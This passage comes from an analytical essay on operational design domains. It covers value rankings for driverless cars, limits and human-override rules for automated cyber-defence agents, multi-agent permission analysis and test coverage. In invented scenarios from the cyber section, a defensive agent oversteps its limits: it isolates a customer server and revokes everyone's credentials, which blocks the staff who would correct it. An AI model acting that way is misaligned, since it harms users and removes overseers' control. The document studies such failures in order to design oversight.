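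Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed an earlier form of this idea, a "moral ODD" that covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. For a car, the moral ODD might include avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries of a moral ODD will stay blurred because people disagree about morals. They also say that checking it takes deliberation and can't be a yes-or-no test. This is a serious problem for anything called an ODD, because ASAM requires an ODD to have a sharp boundary.

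Rakow and Schwammberger (2023), in *Brake or Drive*, asked the narrower question of which moral decisions a vehicle may make in which situations, and which it must make because there is no time to involve a person. The VODD builds on this question and adds conditions that software could check.

### A motorway trip with a 20 per cent limit

A VODD lists the goals that the car may sacrifice on its own authority, in order of importance where there is one. It also has entry conditions, invariants that must hold throughout, and exit conditions that specify who takes over. Rakow and colleagues give this example:

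| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goals | lower emissions, shorter travel time, smooth traffic flow |
| Entry | the car doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Invariants | it is on the motorway in normal traffic, is heading for the agreed destination, and doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 30 seconds |
| Exit to ask the driver | it is 85 per cent confident that the trip will exceed the driver's tolerance of 20 per cent more travel time |
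| Exit to hand over control | it is 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds |

The gap between 60 and 30 seconds stops the car from entering the domain and leaving it again immediately.

Suppose the trip is 100 kilometres and takes 50 minutes at 120 km/h. The driver's tolerance then allows 60 minutes. Air resistance rises with the square of the speed, so driving more slowly saves energy:

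| Speed | Travel time | Extra time | Air resistance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 50 minutes | none | 100% | the car |
| 105 km/h | 57 minutes | 14% | 77% | the car |
| 95 km/h | 63 minutes | 26% | 63% | the driver |

The car may choose 105 km/h by itself, but it has to ask before choosing 95. Driving at 105 km/h to save fuel uses most of the time tolerance, leaving just under three minutes for courtesy to other drivers. The car could still help a line of lorries join the motorway without asking if this added two minutes to the journey.

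The confidence level makes the limit looser than it looks. Suppose the errors in the car's travel-time forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three minutes. At 96 km/h, the car would expect the trip to take 62.5 minutes, 25 per cent longer than the fastest trip. But it would be only 80 per cent confident of exceeding the limit, so it wouldn't have to ask. A driver who meant 20 per cent as a maximum would want the opposite test, in which the car asks unless it is 85 per cent confident of staying below 60 minutes. Even at 105 km/h, the car would narrowly fail that test and have to ask.

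Oddly, this example of ranked values contains no ranking. Rakow and colleagues put all three goals on the same level and leave the trade-offs to the car, so a car that drove at 120 km/h every day and never saved any fuel would comply. A strict ranking would have the opposite problem of allowing no trade-offs. If emissions always came before travel time, the car would slow to 100 km/h and use the whole tolerance, because no saving of time could justify any extra emissions. In either case, the driver's limit is the main constraint on the car's speed.

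### When the driver has to decide

The proposed design estimates the latest moment an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. For a question about three extra minutes, the fallback could be to stay at 105 km/h.

Asking a question is much safer than handing over control, and the example rightly distinguishes between them. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), some drivers of partly automated cars described handovers that made them anxious, including one in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. Others took control by accident when they touched the brake pedal.

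AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a later account by the same researchers, describes a dog running in front of a car. The car can hit the dog, swerve into the oncoming lane or hit the roadside barrier. If the dog is 20 metres away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches it in 1.4 seconds. That is too short to consult a human, so the designers have to settle the priorities beforehand, although many people would want a human to make the decision. The account assumes that swerving or hitting the barrier risks only material damage, which is optimistic because a head-on collision can kill people.

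The VODD is still a design. The 2025 paper contains no simulation or field trial. A shorter refereed version, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity*, followed in July 2026, and its title describes the work as a vision. Nobody appears to have published a test of the VODD or used it since.

### What cyclists mind about being overtaken

Before engineers can rank values, they have to find out which ones matter to people. Rakow and colleagues propose five steps, which work like this for cyclists who feel intimidated when driverless cars overtake them:

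1. The developers make rough, cautious assumptions about what people value, such as the cyclists' comfort.
2. They build a simple model of a car and a cyclist, with the goals, beliefs and possible actions of each. The car's beliefs include what it considers a safe distance.
3. They search the model for conflicts. To bring these out, they let the simulated car give comfort little weight, and find legal overtakes that would still be unpleasant.
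4. They show these scenes to cyclists, varying the light and the road surface.
5. They correct the model and the assumed values, then repeat the search and the discussions until the results match people's expectations well enough.

In the discussions, cyclists might say that they mind splashing water, noise or a blocked view as much as the distance itself. Such discussions are better than asking people to choose from a list of abstract values, because few cyclists would think to mention splashing water when asked about respect.

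The developers can then fix the problem by giving the car sensors that detect signs of discomfort, forbidding close overtaking, or letting the car arrive later. A ban on close overtaking on wet roads would address the cyclists' complaint without any ranking of values, because the car can measure both its distance from a cyclist and whether the road is wet.

The method has no clear stopping point, since the developers decide when the results match expectations well enough. They also decide whom to invite, so people who gave up cycling because cars frightened them may never see the simulation. If cyclists want two metres of space while bus passengers behind the car want the car to overtake quickly, the discussions will clarify the disagreement but not settle it.

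### Conditions and objectives

A physical condition, such as a limit on rain, determines whether the system may operate, while a value ranking guides its choice among options that are already permitted. A car can apply the ranking "save fuel before time" only when it has at least two options to compare.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that an ODD describes where a driving system may operate but not what it must do there, and they propose a separate catalogue of 21 behaviours to fill the gap. They treat safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that apply at the same time, and decline to rank them.

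The main alternative to the VODD keeps a ranking but puts it in a specification of the car's behaviour. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method that the company nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. The rulebook then compares outcomes:

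Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

A car may cross a double solid line to avoid hitting an obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. If two conflicting rules have no ranking between them, the rulebook does not determine which outcome to choose.

There is a good argument for including at least some of these limits in the ODD. Regulators and passengers would know in advance which decisions the car may make itself, much as the care-home robot's autonomy envelope limits which actions it may take alone. Priorities can also affect the safety evidence. A car that puts traffic flow before comfort may leave smaller gaps and brake harder, so tests of a version that prioritizes comfort provide little evidence about its safety.

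The argument against this is that the ODD would then mix conditions with objectives. If a driver raised the tolerance from 20 to 30 per cent, the car's ODD would change even though its ability to drive on the motorway had not. SAE International gives each driving feature exactly one ODD, but a fleet of 10,000 cars could have thousands if drivers set their own tolerances. It would also be unclear how a car should respond to leaving its ODD. A car that leaves its ODD because of fog may need to stop, but it would make no sense for a car to stop because it was going to arrive three minutes late.

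It is probably better to keep the ranking in a behaviour specification and to put the points where the car must ask or hand over in the operating envelope, next to the speed limits. The safety case should name the version of the ranking that the testers used. Rakow and colleagues could accept much of this, since they describe the VODD as a complement to the ordinary ODD.

### Who may set the ranking

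In the motorway example, the driver sets the tolerance. That seems fair for travel time, because the driver is the one who arrives late. But emissions and traffic jams mostly affect other people, and if the driver sets the tolerance to zero, the car can't do anything for them that would make the trip longer.

Rakow and Schwammberger would give the legislator's moral theory the highest priority and the manufacturer's a much lower one. An individual's wishes about fuel and travel time could also count, and the car might learn these from experience. Censi and colleagues similarly think that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities.

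Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between two unranked rules in a rulebook, or a new rule below all the others, never reverses a strict preference between outcomes that the rulebook already contained. A legislature could therefore rank only what it cares about, such as life before property and property before comfort. The manufacturer could then fill in some of the gaps, and the owner could add "save fuel" at the bottom, without either of them overturning what the legislature had decided.

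But the legislature would still have to agree on a ranking, and people's judgements differ. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a ranking of driving rules with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. The ranking agreed with the group's preference about 81 per cent of the time. That is close to the best one could hope for, because the typical participant agreed with the group only about 84 per cent of the time.

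The best ranking also depended on the situation. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When Chang and colleagues tuned the ranking for each scenario, its match with people's answers rose to about 86 per cent, though some of that gain may come from fitting the ranking to the same answers used to score it. A legislature can't debate a new ranking for every street scene, so it would have to set conditions for when each ranking applies. This is perhaps the best reason to keep the ranking and the ODD closely linked.

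### How an inspector could find a violation

Violations are easiest to detect when an authority has already turned its priorities into rules. The UK Highway Code gives more responsibility to road users who can do more harm, and it specifies when drivers should give way to pedestrians. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns part of this guidance into a check that records a violation if the car should yield and doesn't. The check is narrower than the Code's principle of responsibility because drivers can also endanger pedestrians in ways unrelated to yielding.

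Such checks can find faults. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checked whether 20 driverless systems obeyed Chinese traffic law during a national competition, held on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings.

It is harder to show that a car has violated a ranking of rules than a single rule, because the ranking may require the car to break a lower-ranked rule. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes monitors that also check whether an exception justified breaking a rule. To check this, an inspector needs to know which rules were in conflict.

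In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) present a planner that puts safety first, then regulations, comfort and efficiency. Ten times a second, it plans the next three seconds and logs how far the plan departs from each rule. In 150 simulated scenarios, it did about as well as a replay of the human driver on safety and traffic rules overall, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

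The planner doesn't apply its ranking strictly. It multiplies the square of each violation by a weight, which is much larger for safety than for efficiency, and minimises the sum of these and some other terms. Suppose the weights are 1,000 and 1. A safety violation of 0.02 then adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the total, while an efficiency violation of 1 adds 1. The planner would accept the small safety violation to avoid the large efficiency violation, even though safety ranks higher. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that they built in a bias towards the ranking, so an inspector who expected a strict order would find departures from it that the design allows.

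When goals have no ranking between them, as in the motorway example, the inspector needs a different test. Rakow and colleagues suggest checking for patterns over a whole trip, such as putting the environment before driving efficiency for more than half of the distance. If driving at 105 km/h counts as putting the environment first, a car that drove at that speed for 60 of the 100 kilometres would pass, and one that did so for 40 would fail. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

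The inspector would also need a record of the options the car rejected, with the travel time and emissions it predicted for each. Without this record, the inspector could not tell whether the car drove fast because it ignored emissions or because driving more slowly would have held up the traffic. The predictions come from the car's own software, so if it overestimated the delay from every considerate manoeuvre, rejecting the manoeuvre would always appear justified. The inspector could detect this by comparing predicted and actual times on trips where the car did slow down.

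## Limits on automated cyber defence

The operating limits of software agents that defend computer networks are almost entirely non-physical. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, use these agents to respond to threats. An agent can cut a server off from the network or cancel a user's login within seconds, and if it misclassifies ordinary work as an attack, the agent itself causes an outage. Most organisations still keep a person involved. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 14 per cent of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions alone, and 70 per cent let it act only with human approval.

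The idea of an ODD for software is a few years old. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf included an organisation's data, computing power and money in an AI system's ODD and wanted assessors to search these categories for hazards. In *SecODD* (2026), Kang, Yun and Choi propose an ODD that also determines, at the moment of action, whether a defensive agent may proceed.

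### Assets, times, data and responses

Kang and colleagues define the domain as a set of permitted combinations:

security ODD ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses

One combination of device, time, data and action might be a test laptop, normal working hours, internal data and isolation from the network. Before isolating the laptop, the agent checks whether its operational design domain includes that combination.

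The worked example sets limits for an agent in a company's security centre. The agent may act on devices outside the live production systems and on sandboxed accounts, but not on production access roles or customer-facing services. It may act during supervised normal operation and approved periods with few changes, but not during maintenance, migrations, software deployments or change freezes. Its domain includes public data, internal data and data rated low under a Korean security scheme, but excludes sensitive personal data and trade secrets. The agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate a single machine. It may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation or change policies that affect several customers of a shared service.

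"Forbidden" has a different effect in each of these lists. For a forbidden asset, the agent needs approval from two people before it isolates anything or revokes access. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent can only give advice. For sensitive data, it needs explicit permission beforehand. If the agent carries out a forbidden response, the organisation loses its "Mitigation Safe Harbor", a set of seven conditions for showing that it took due care. Kang and colleagues don't intend this as legal immunity.

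The lists also leave gaps. They neither permit nor forbid operation on an ordinary night with nobody on duty, when an attacker might well strike. The rule for assets lets the agent revoke a sandboxed account's access, but the list of permitted responses doesn't include revocation. Engineers would have to settle both points before software could apply the example.

### Control states and the chance to intervene

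The agent is always in one of four control states:

- In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person approves it.
- In the reversible automated state, it acts alone, but must be able to undo the action within a set time. Quarantining one machine is an example.
- In the high-impact automated state, it takes actions that somebody authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards. An example is freezing the account that a critical program uses to log in.
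- In the halt state, it stops and keeps only minimal authority.

Halting a defensive agent is the counterpart of stopping a car to reach a minimal risk condition, but it offers less protection because the attacker carries on. An organisation therefore needs other defences that work without the agent.

Kang and colleagues also define the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a time limit, given the agent's control state and the time. They would estimate this probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channels work and who is on call. They report no estimate because they haven't measured a working centre.

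The framework's audit checks whether the 95th percentile of override times is within the limit. An auditor should calculate this figure separately for each shift, because pooled figures can conceal slow overrides at night. Suppose staff could override 98 per cent of 900 daytime actions within the limit, but only 70 per cent of 100 night-time actions. The centre would pass on its pooled figures, with 952 of 1,000 actions within the limit, even though nobody could intervene in time in 30 per cent of the night-time cases.

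A quick acknowledgement may also come from someone who clicked without reading. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest occasionally adding a harmless but wrong proposal to the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. This would be a useful addition to the logs, which can't show whether a reviewer understood the action.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

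Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. They audit each by checking whether the action was within the ODD, whether at least 95 per cent of the required evidence was available, whether a person could intervene in time, and whether the organisation had rehearsed its recovery. The results illustrate the audit's logic and aren't measurements from a working security centre.

In the first scenario, an agent detects a program renaming files in bulk on a critical application server. Ransomware often does this while encrypting files. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service for customers.

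The action fails only the ODD check, because the agent had no record of the migration. The evidence is complete, a person could have intervened, and the rollback works. Better detection might not have helped, since bulk renaming looks much the same whether a criminal or the company's own engineers started it. The agent needed the change calendar that listed the migration, much as someone would need an airport's records to tell a permitted late landing from a forbidden one.

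It is unclear whether the ODD was incomplete or the calendar data feed failed. The worked example forbids automated containment during migrations, but the ODD declared in the scenario doesn't include the migration window. Either nobody wrote a rule about migrations, or the rule existed but this migration wasn't in the calendar. Kang and colleagues mainly blame the organisation for not keeping the agent's information up to date, which fits the second explanation better.

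They recommend that the agent give advice but take no action when change information is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything. The first remedy works only if the agent can tell a missing calendar from an empty one. The calendar software could send a time-stamped message every few minutes, even when there are no changes to report. If the messages stopped, the agent could stop relying on the calendar.

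The action in the scenario is also less reversible than it is labelled. Kang and colleagues put the agent in the reversible state, but they give freezing a program's account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. High-impact actions on customer-facing systems need two approvals, and the scenario mentions none. With the stricter label, the action would probably have failed the human-oversight check too.

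### A clock error that locks everyone out

The second scenario involves one-time login codes, which a user's phone and the server each calculate from a shared secret and the current time. The codes typically change every 30 seconds. If maintenance leaves the server's clock two minutes off, its codes are four steps out of sync with the phones' codes, and it rejects correct logins. The agent detects a burst of failures, classifies it as attackers trying stolen passwords, and revokes everyone's credentials.

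The agent's response to the failed logins fails the operational design domain (ODD) check because the agent had no signal that maintenance was under way. It also fails the human oversight check because the agent alerted a person only after acting. A maintenance flag would have changed the meaning of the failed logins and forced the agent to give advice or halt.

Revocation could even make recovery harder. Users who were still logged in would need a new code, which the login system would reject because of the faulty clock. These users might include the staff who should override the agent, and the revocation would then make them less likely to be able to correct it. The override therefore has to work without the ordinary login system.

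Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default powers and require both a security supervisor and the owner of the identity system to approve it. In the meantime, the agent could limit the rate of login attempts or block particular sources, which would do less damage if the alarm were false.

In April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' login tokens by mistake, and it cancelled the tokens as a precaution. According to its statement, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the clean-up "inadvertently generated alerts" that users' credentials might have leaked. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reported that users at numerous organisations were locked out, including some who didn't use passwords. No AI agent chose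 the response, but one system flagged ordinary maintenance in another as a possible attack. Customers couldn't have put this maintenance in their own calendars because Microsoft was doing it.

### Conditions and actions in one set

The definition allows any subset of the possible combinations, so the ODD need not have product form, in which every allowed value of one dimension can be combined with every allowed value of the others. The ODD in the worked example doesn't have this form, because the agent may isolate a test laptop and may presumably raise an alert about a production server, but may not isolate the production server on its own.

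The ODD therefore needs rules that link its four lists, such as "isolate production servers only with two approvals". Separate lists can't fully describe the ODD, just as separate ranges couldn't for the aircraft camera.

The asset, time and data dimensions describe the situation, while the response dimension is what the agent proposes to do about it. There is therefore no complete combination to check until the agent proposes a response. Snow alone can put a car outside its ODD, but this agent can be outside its ODD only in relation to a proposed action.

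The same information can be arranged more clearly as a function that gives the permitted responses for each situation:

permitted(asset, time, data) = every response whose combination with them is in the ODD

If the function returns "observe" and "alert", the agent can keep working but may take only those actions. If it returns nothing, the situation is outside the ODD. Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction for software agents in finance. Their ODD covers matters such as the use case, customers and jurisdiction, while separate lists cover permitted and prohibited actions.

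Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, also separate permitted actions from the subjects an agent may deal with, but they add governance rules that apply to combinations of situation and action. They can therefore express a rule such as "no isolation during a migration" without putting everything into one set. Every step the agent takes must satisfy all the conditions.

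How long an action lasts also matters, as it did for the care-home robot's rest hours. If the agent isolates a server at 21:55 and a migration starts at 22:00, the server is still isolated during a period when isolation is forbidden. The ODD would therefore need a rule for ending or reviewing actions that continue into such periods.

### The exception for severe incidents

A fixed ODD can also protect an attacker. Microsoft lets administrators exclude devices and users from its automated attack response, but advises against it because exclusions can make the protection less effective. Kang and colleagues address this with an exception that depends on context, such as the severity of an incident.

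Their definition of the exception conflicts with how they use it. Formally, it applies to combinations already in the ODD, so it could only select among them. But in their example, strong signs of ransomware and a fresh attestation (a recent check that a system is in a trustworthy state) may temporarily allow the agent to isolate production systems that the ODD otherwise forbids. Their audit rule also accepts an action that satisfies either the ODD or the exception. The two readings are:

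- selecting: the action must be in the ODD and satisfy the exception
- widening: the action must be in the ODD or satisfy the exception

The example makes sense only if the exception widens the operational design domain. The gain from widening it could be large. If ransomware starts on one server and the number of infected servers doubles every three minutes, 32 are infected after 15 minutes. An agent that acts in the first minute might lose one server, while an agent that waits 15 minutes for two approvals could lose 32.

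But the exception could also allow the mistake in the migration scenario. Bulk renaming may well count as a strong sign of ransomware, and a fresh attestation contains no information about planned changes. If those were the only conditions, the agent could isolate the customer-facing server and pass the ODD check that it failed before. An attacker could then imitate ransomware to make the company's own defences shut down its services.

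The exception also weakens any earlier certification. The safe harbour requires independent tests within the declared ODD, so testers may never have examined the additional actions. These actions have the greatest consequences, and the agent would take them in an emergency, when its information is probably least reliable.

The formula for scoring the organisation's accountability adds to the confusion. It applies one penalty when an action is outside the ODD, another that grows as the chance of human intervention falls, and a third when the organisation has broken the safe-harbour conditions. The first penalty is stated without the exception, so an emergency isolation could pass the audit as permitted and still incur the penalty for being outside the ODD.

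A better approach would be to make incident severity a fifth dimension and list the emergency combinations in advance. Assessors could then test whether the agent isolates a production server during a simulated attack and during a simulated migration. The agent would have no authority in an emergency that nobody had anticipated, but a person could still act.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes this approach further. An accountable person authorises in advance a set of actions that can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate, and the agent may take these at machine speed. Any other action needs approval, and the agent may not take it if there is no time to wait. Hsu and colleagues are similarly strict about certification. Under their scheme, expanding to a new ODD or adding a more consequential type of action ordinarily voids an agent's existing reliability profile.

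### Permissions that combine across agents

SecODD checks one action at a time, but several agents together may do something none could do alone. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to find such combinations before deployment. The theory extends least privilege, the security principle that each user or program should have only the permissions it needs.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down through divisions and departments to individual files and queues. The "blast radius" of two actions measures how far apart their resources are:

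blast radius = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, a finance resource and an engineering resource both belong to the operations division, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, their blast radius is 1.75 × ⅛, or about 0.22. For resources in different top-level divisions, it is 1.75 × ½, or about 0.88. Actions on the same resource have a blast radius of 0.

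One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. The theory ignores links whose span is below a chosen threshold. It then sets three conditions:

- No agent may hold, or reach through other agents, two actions with a blast radius above a set budget.
- Somebody must have authorised every remaining link.
- No linked agents may form a dangerous combination, such as one agent influencing another while also controlling the approval that gives it access.

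In the example, the budget is 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal records in another division, so it exceeds the budget by itself. A second agent handles wire transfers and writes to an approval queue. A third reads that queue and has access to a software release that the queue controls. The second and third agents are each within budget at 0.22, but together they fail the third condition. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could easily miss this.

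Parisel proves that for any three resources, the distance between two of them never exceeds the larger of their distances to the third. The proof requires the highest value of F, the sensitivity factor, to be less than four times the lowest. Each level of the tree changes the other factor fourfold, so a difference in sensitivity then never outweighs a level. Parisel also proves that lowering the threshold or adding agents to a group never removes a warning about a dangerous combination, so an auditor who is unsure of the threshold can lower it without losing any of these warnings.

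These proofs don't show that a passing system is safe. Parisel claims no theorem about enforcement, and a warning means only that a configuration needs review. SecODD has no comparable theorems, but an auditor with accurate logs and a precise ODD could establish whether a particular action was permitted. Tuan and Sanyal certify agents from simulated tests, which can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain. In their pilot, the scenarios their method generated covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements they checked.

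Least autonomy would have missed both of SecODD's failures. Parisel's analysis leaves out time, workflow state and conditional approvals, so it gives the same result during a migration as on any other day. It also leaves out availability, which the isolated server and the locked-out users lost.

SecODD has a corresponding weakness. Suppose one agent maintains the company's equipment list and wrongly relabels a production server as a test machine. The defensive agent reads the label and isolates the server, apparently within its ODD. Parisel's analysis could flag the link between the two agents before either acted, if the link's span reached the threshold. The company could then require a person to approve any change to a production label.

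## Whether the dimensions can be checked separately

In all eight cases, conditions of different kinds affect one another, but they can sometimes still be checked separately. The table applies the three meanings of "orthogonal" to each case, starting with product form, in which allowed values can be combined freely.

| Case | Product form | Statistical independence | Separate certification |
|---|---|---|---|
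| Care-home robot | No: the safe speed depends on the light | Unknown: the published failure rates are illustrative | Only with shared thresholds: safe speed depends on both sight and brakes |
| Aircraft functions | No: blur shortens the usable distance | No: landing speed varies with the weather | Partly: a curfew can stand alone, but blur and distance can't |
| Drone zones | No: the clinic requires a permit only by day | Unlikely: most pilots probably fly by day too | Mostly: authorities set zones without examining drones |
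| German driverless cars | No: a car may suit one street and not another | Unlikely: operators choose areas that suit their cars | Partly: the area authority relies on the vehicle permit |
| Closed roads in California | Yes: a closed lane is off limits in any weather | No: closures come with debris and road crews | Partly: officials close the lane, but the car has to recognise this |
| Robots in private homes | No: a resident may see her bedroom, a contractor may not | Unlikely: people use bedrooms mostly at night | Partly: an auditor can test a no-go zone alone, but not what a company does with images |
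| Ranked values in traffic | No: the best ranking changes with the scene | No: slower driving saves fuel but takes longer | No: a new ranking can change gaps and braking |
| Cyber defence | No: the agent may isolate a laptop but not a production server | No: maintenance causes alarms that look like attacks | Only with linking rules, such as no isolation during a migration |

Several verdicts on statistical independence are guesses, because nobody has published how often these conditions occur together.

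The California closures have product form because a closure applies whatever the other conditions are, so an officer can close a lane without knowing how well a car brakes in the rain.

Drone zones lack product form, but this causes little trouble because the same authority sets both the hours and the permit requirement. Dependence between dimensions matters mainly when different assessors check them, as with the care-home robot's sight and brakes.

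### Four kinds of coupling

A coupling is a case in which a condition on one dimension affects what is safe or permitted on another. The cases contain four kinds:

- **A changed limit.** Poor light lowers the care-home robot's safe speed, and standing passengers lower a shuttle's permitted acceleration.
- **Lost evidence.** Once a care home bans cameras from the bathroom, tests of the robot with its camera on no longer apply there.
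- **An override.** A police order outranks an empty lane. In the cyber example, strong signs of ransomware can override the ban on isolating production systems.
- **A forbidden fallback.** A car that has left its ODD normally stops, but firefighters may need it to leave.

Assessors can write a changed limit as a condition, such as "at most 0.5 metres per second in poor light". Lost evidence takes more work, because somebody has to repeat the tests without the camera. It is also easy to overlook, since every physical range in the ODD stays the same. For an override, the assessors have to agree which rule takes precedence. If a fallback is forbidden, they have to provide another.

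### How many dimensions there are

The number of dimensions is a choice. ISO sorts road conditions into three classes, Bensalem and colleagues use five dimensions, and Kang and colleagues use four lists. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) uses two numbers for the same farm machine. It divides the ODD into four categories: the work process, scenery, environment and moving objects. Its model for deriving test scenarios has seven layers. Six come from PEGASUS, a project on testing automated road vehicles, and cover the ground, infrastructure, temporary changes, objects, weather and light, and digital information. The seventh is the work process.

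Farm machines need this extra layer because they change the field as they work. Felske and colleagues describe each change with a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For example, a stubble field becomes a cultivated field when a cultivator passes over it, and a crop 70 centimetres high is cut to 20 by the cutter bar. The process layer is therefore coupled to the others by design. Cultivation also raises dust, which may hide a person from the tractor's camera, and testing the camera only while the tractor stands still would miss this.

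Whether an ODD has product form depends partly on how its writer groups the conditions. Weather and speed fail the swap test in ISO's example, where a car may drive at 60 km/h in dry weather but not in rain. If 30 and 60 km/h are the only speeds, the writer could merge weather and speed into one dimension with three allowed values: dry at 30, dry at 60 and rain at 30. If those three values are safe on every permitted road, the merged dimension and road type together have product form. Merging everything into a single dimension would remove every failure of the swap test, but it would leave nothing to certify separately. A better approach is to group the conditions so that as few dependencies as possible remain between dimensions.

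Felske and colleagues refine their ODD by comparing it with invented scenarios. The ODD initially covers all European fields. They limit slopes to 10 per cent after considering a scenario in the Alpine foothills, and exclude snow and frozen ground after considering one with a snow-covered field. They also exclude people 2 metres or taller, because the imagined detection software might mistake them for trees.

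The slope limit is practical because a farmer can keep the tractor off steep fields, but the height limit is not, because a tall walker may enter the field anyway. To notice, the tractor would have to recognise a person its software mistakes for a tree. These examples illustrate the method, and the resulting ODD was not tested on a tractor in a field.

### Five accurate checks can miss a dangerous combination

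Suppose a robot checks each of five dimensions separately, and each check is right 98 per cent of the time. How often all five are right depends on whether their errors coincide:

| How the errors occur | All five checks right |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 90% |
| Independently | 0.98⁵ = 90.4% |
| Always all five together | 98% |

If each of the five checks is right 98 per cent of the time, all five are right together between 90 and 98 per cent of the time, however their errors are related. To guarantee 98 per cent for all five, each check would have to be right 99.6 per cent of the time.

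If the robot is inside its ODD, a false alarm from any of the five checks stops it, so it could stop needlessly up to 10 per cent of the time. If one dimension is out of range, the robot carries on only if the check on that dimension misses the problem, which happens at most 2 per cent of the time.

Forbidden combinations are a bigger problem. Suppose the light and the speed are each within range, but the robot is going too fast for the light. Each of the five checks covers only one dimension, so all five should pass, and they do at least 90 per cent of the time. More accurate checks would miss the problem more often, and five perfect ones would miss it every time. The robot needs a further check that compares light with speed.

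### Tests that look for couplings

Testers can look for dangerous combinations before the robot goes into service. If each of the five dimensions has five values, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Three smaller designs leave out most of them:

| Design | Tests | Pairs of values covered, out of 250 | Triples covered, out of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one dimension at a time | 21 | 90 | 130 |
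| Cover every pair | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Cover every triple | 125 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Test everything | 3,125 | 250 | 1,250 |

The 21 tests consist of one baseline and four changes to each dimension. If the baseline is good light and moderate speed, this design never tests poor light at full speed. It helps find the range of each dimension, but it can't reveal a coupling between two values that both differ from the baseline.

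Four more tests are enough to cover every pair of values from different dimensions. If the values on each dimension are numbered from 0 to 4, the first two dimensions can take the values a and b in all 25 combinations, and the other three can take the remainders of a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b after division by 5. The values on any two dimensions then determine a and b, so each pair occurs in exactly one test.

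This design would find the problem with light and speed, provided the robot fails when the testers try that pair. But it covers only a fifth of the triples, so it could easily miss a three-way coupling, such as the one between high speed, poor visibility and a distracted driver. The 125-test design includes every triple but only a fifth of the combinations of four values. The designs may also contain impossible conditions, such as snow in hot weather, which testers have to replace without losing the other pairs in the same test.

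### Why coverage isn't a probability of safety

A pair counts as covered after a single test. If the robot fails one time in ten in poor light at full speed, a single test of that pair will miss the problem nine times out of ten. A covering design also uses every value about equally often, even if the robot encounters some values every day and others once a year.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with an object detector and COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. The experimenters selected test images to cover combinations of two, three and four properties. The selected images did not reflect how often the properties occurred, and the stricter designs resembled the training data less. The tests also did not reproduce the developer's quality figures.

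*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the software would be right on about 90.7 per cent of random pictures of German cats and dogs. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the cat and dog results four to three.

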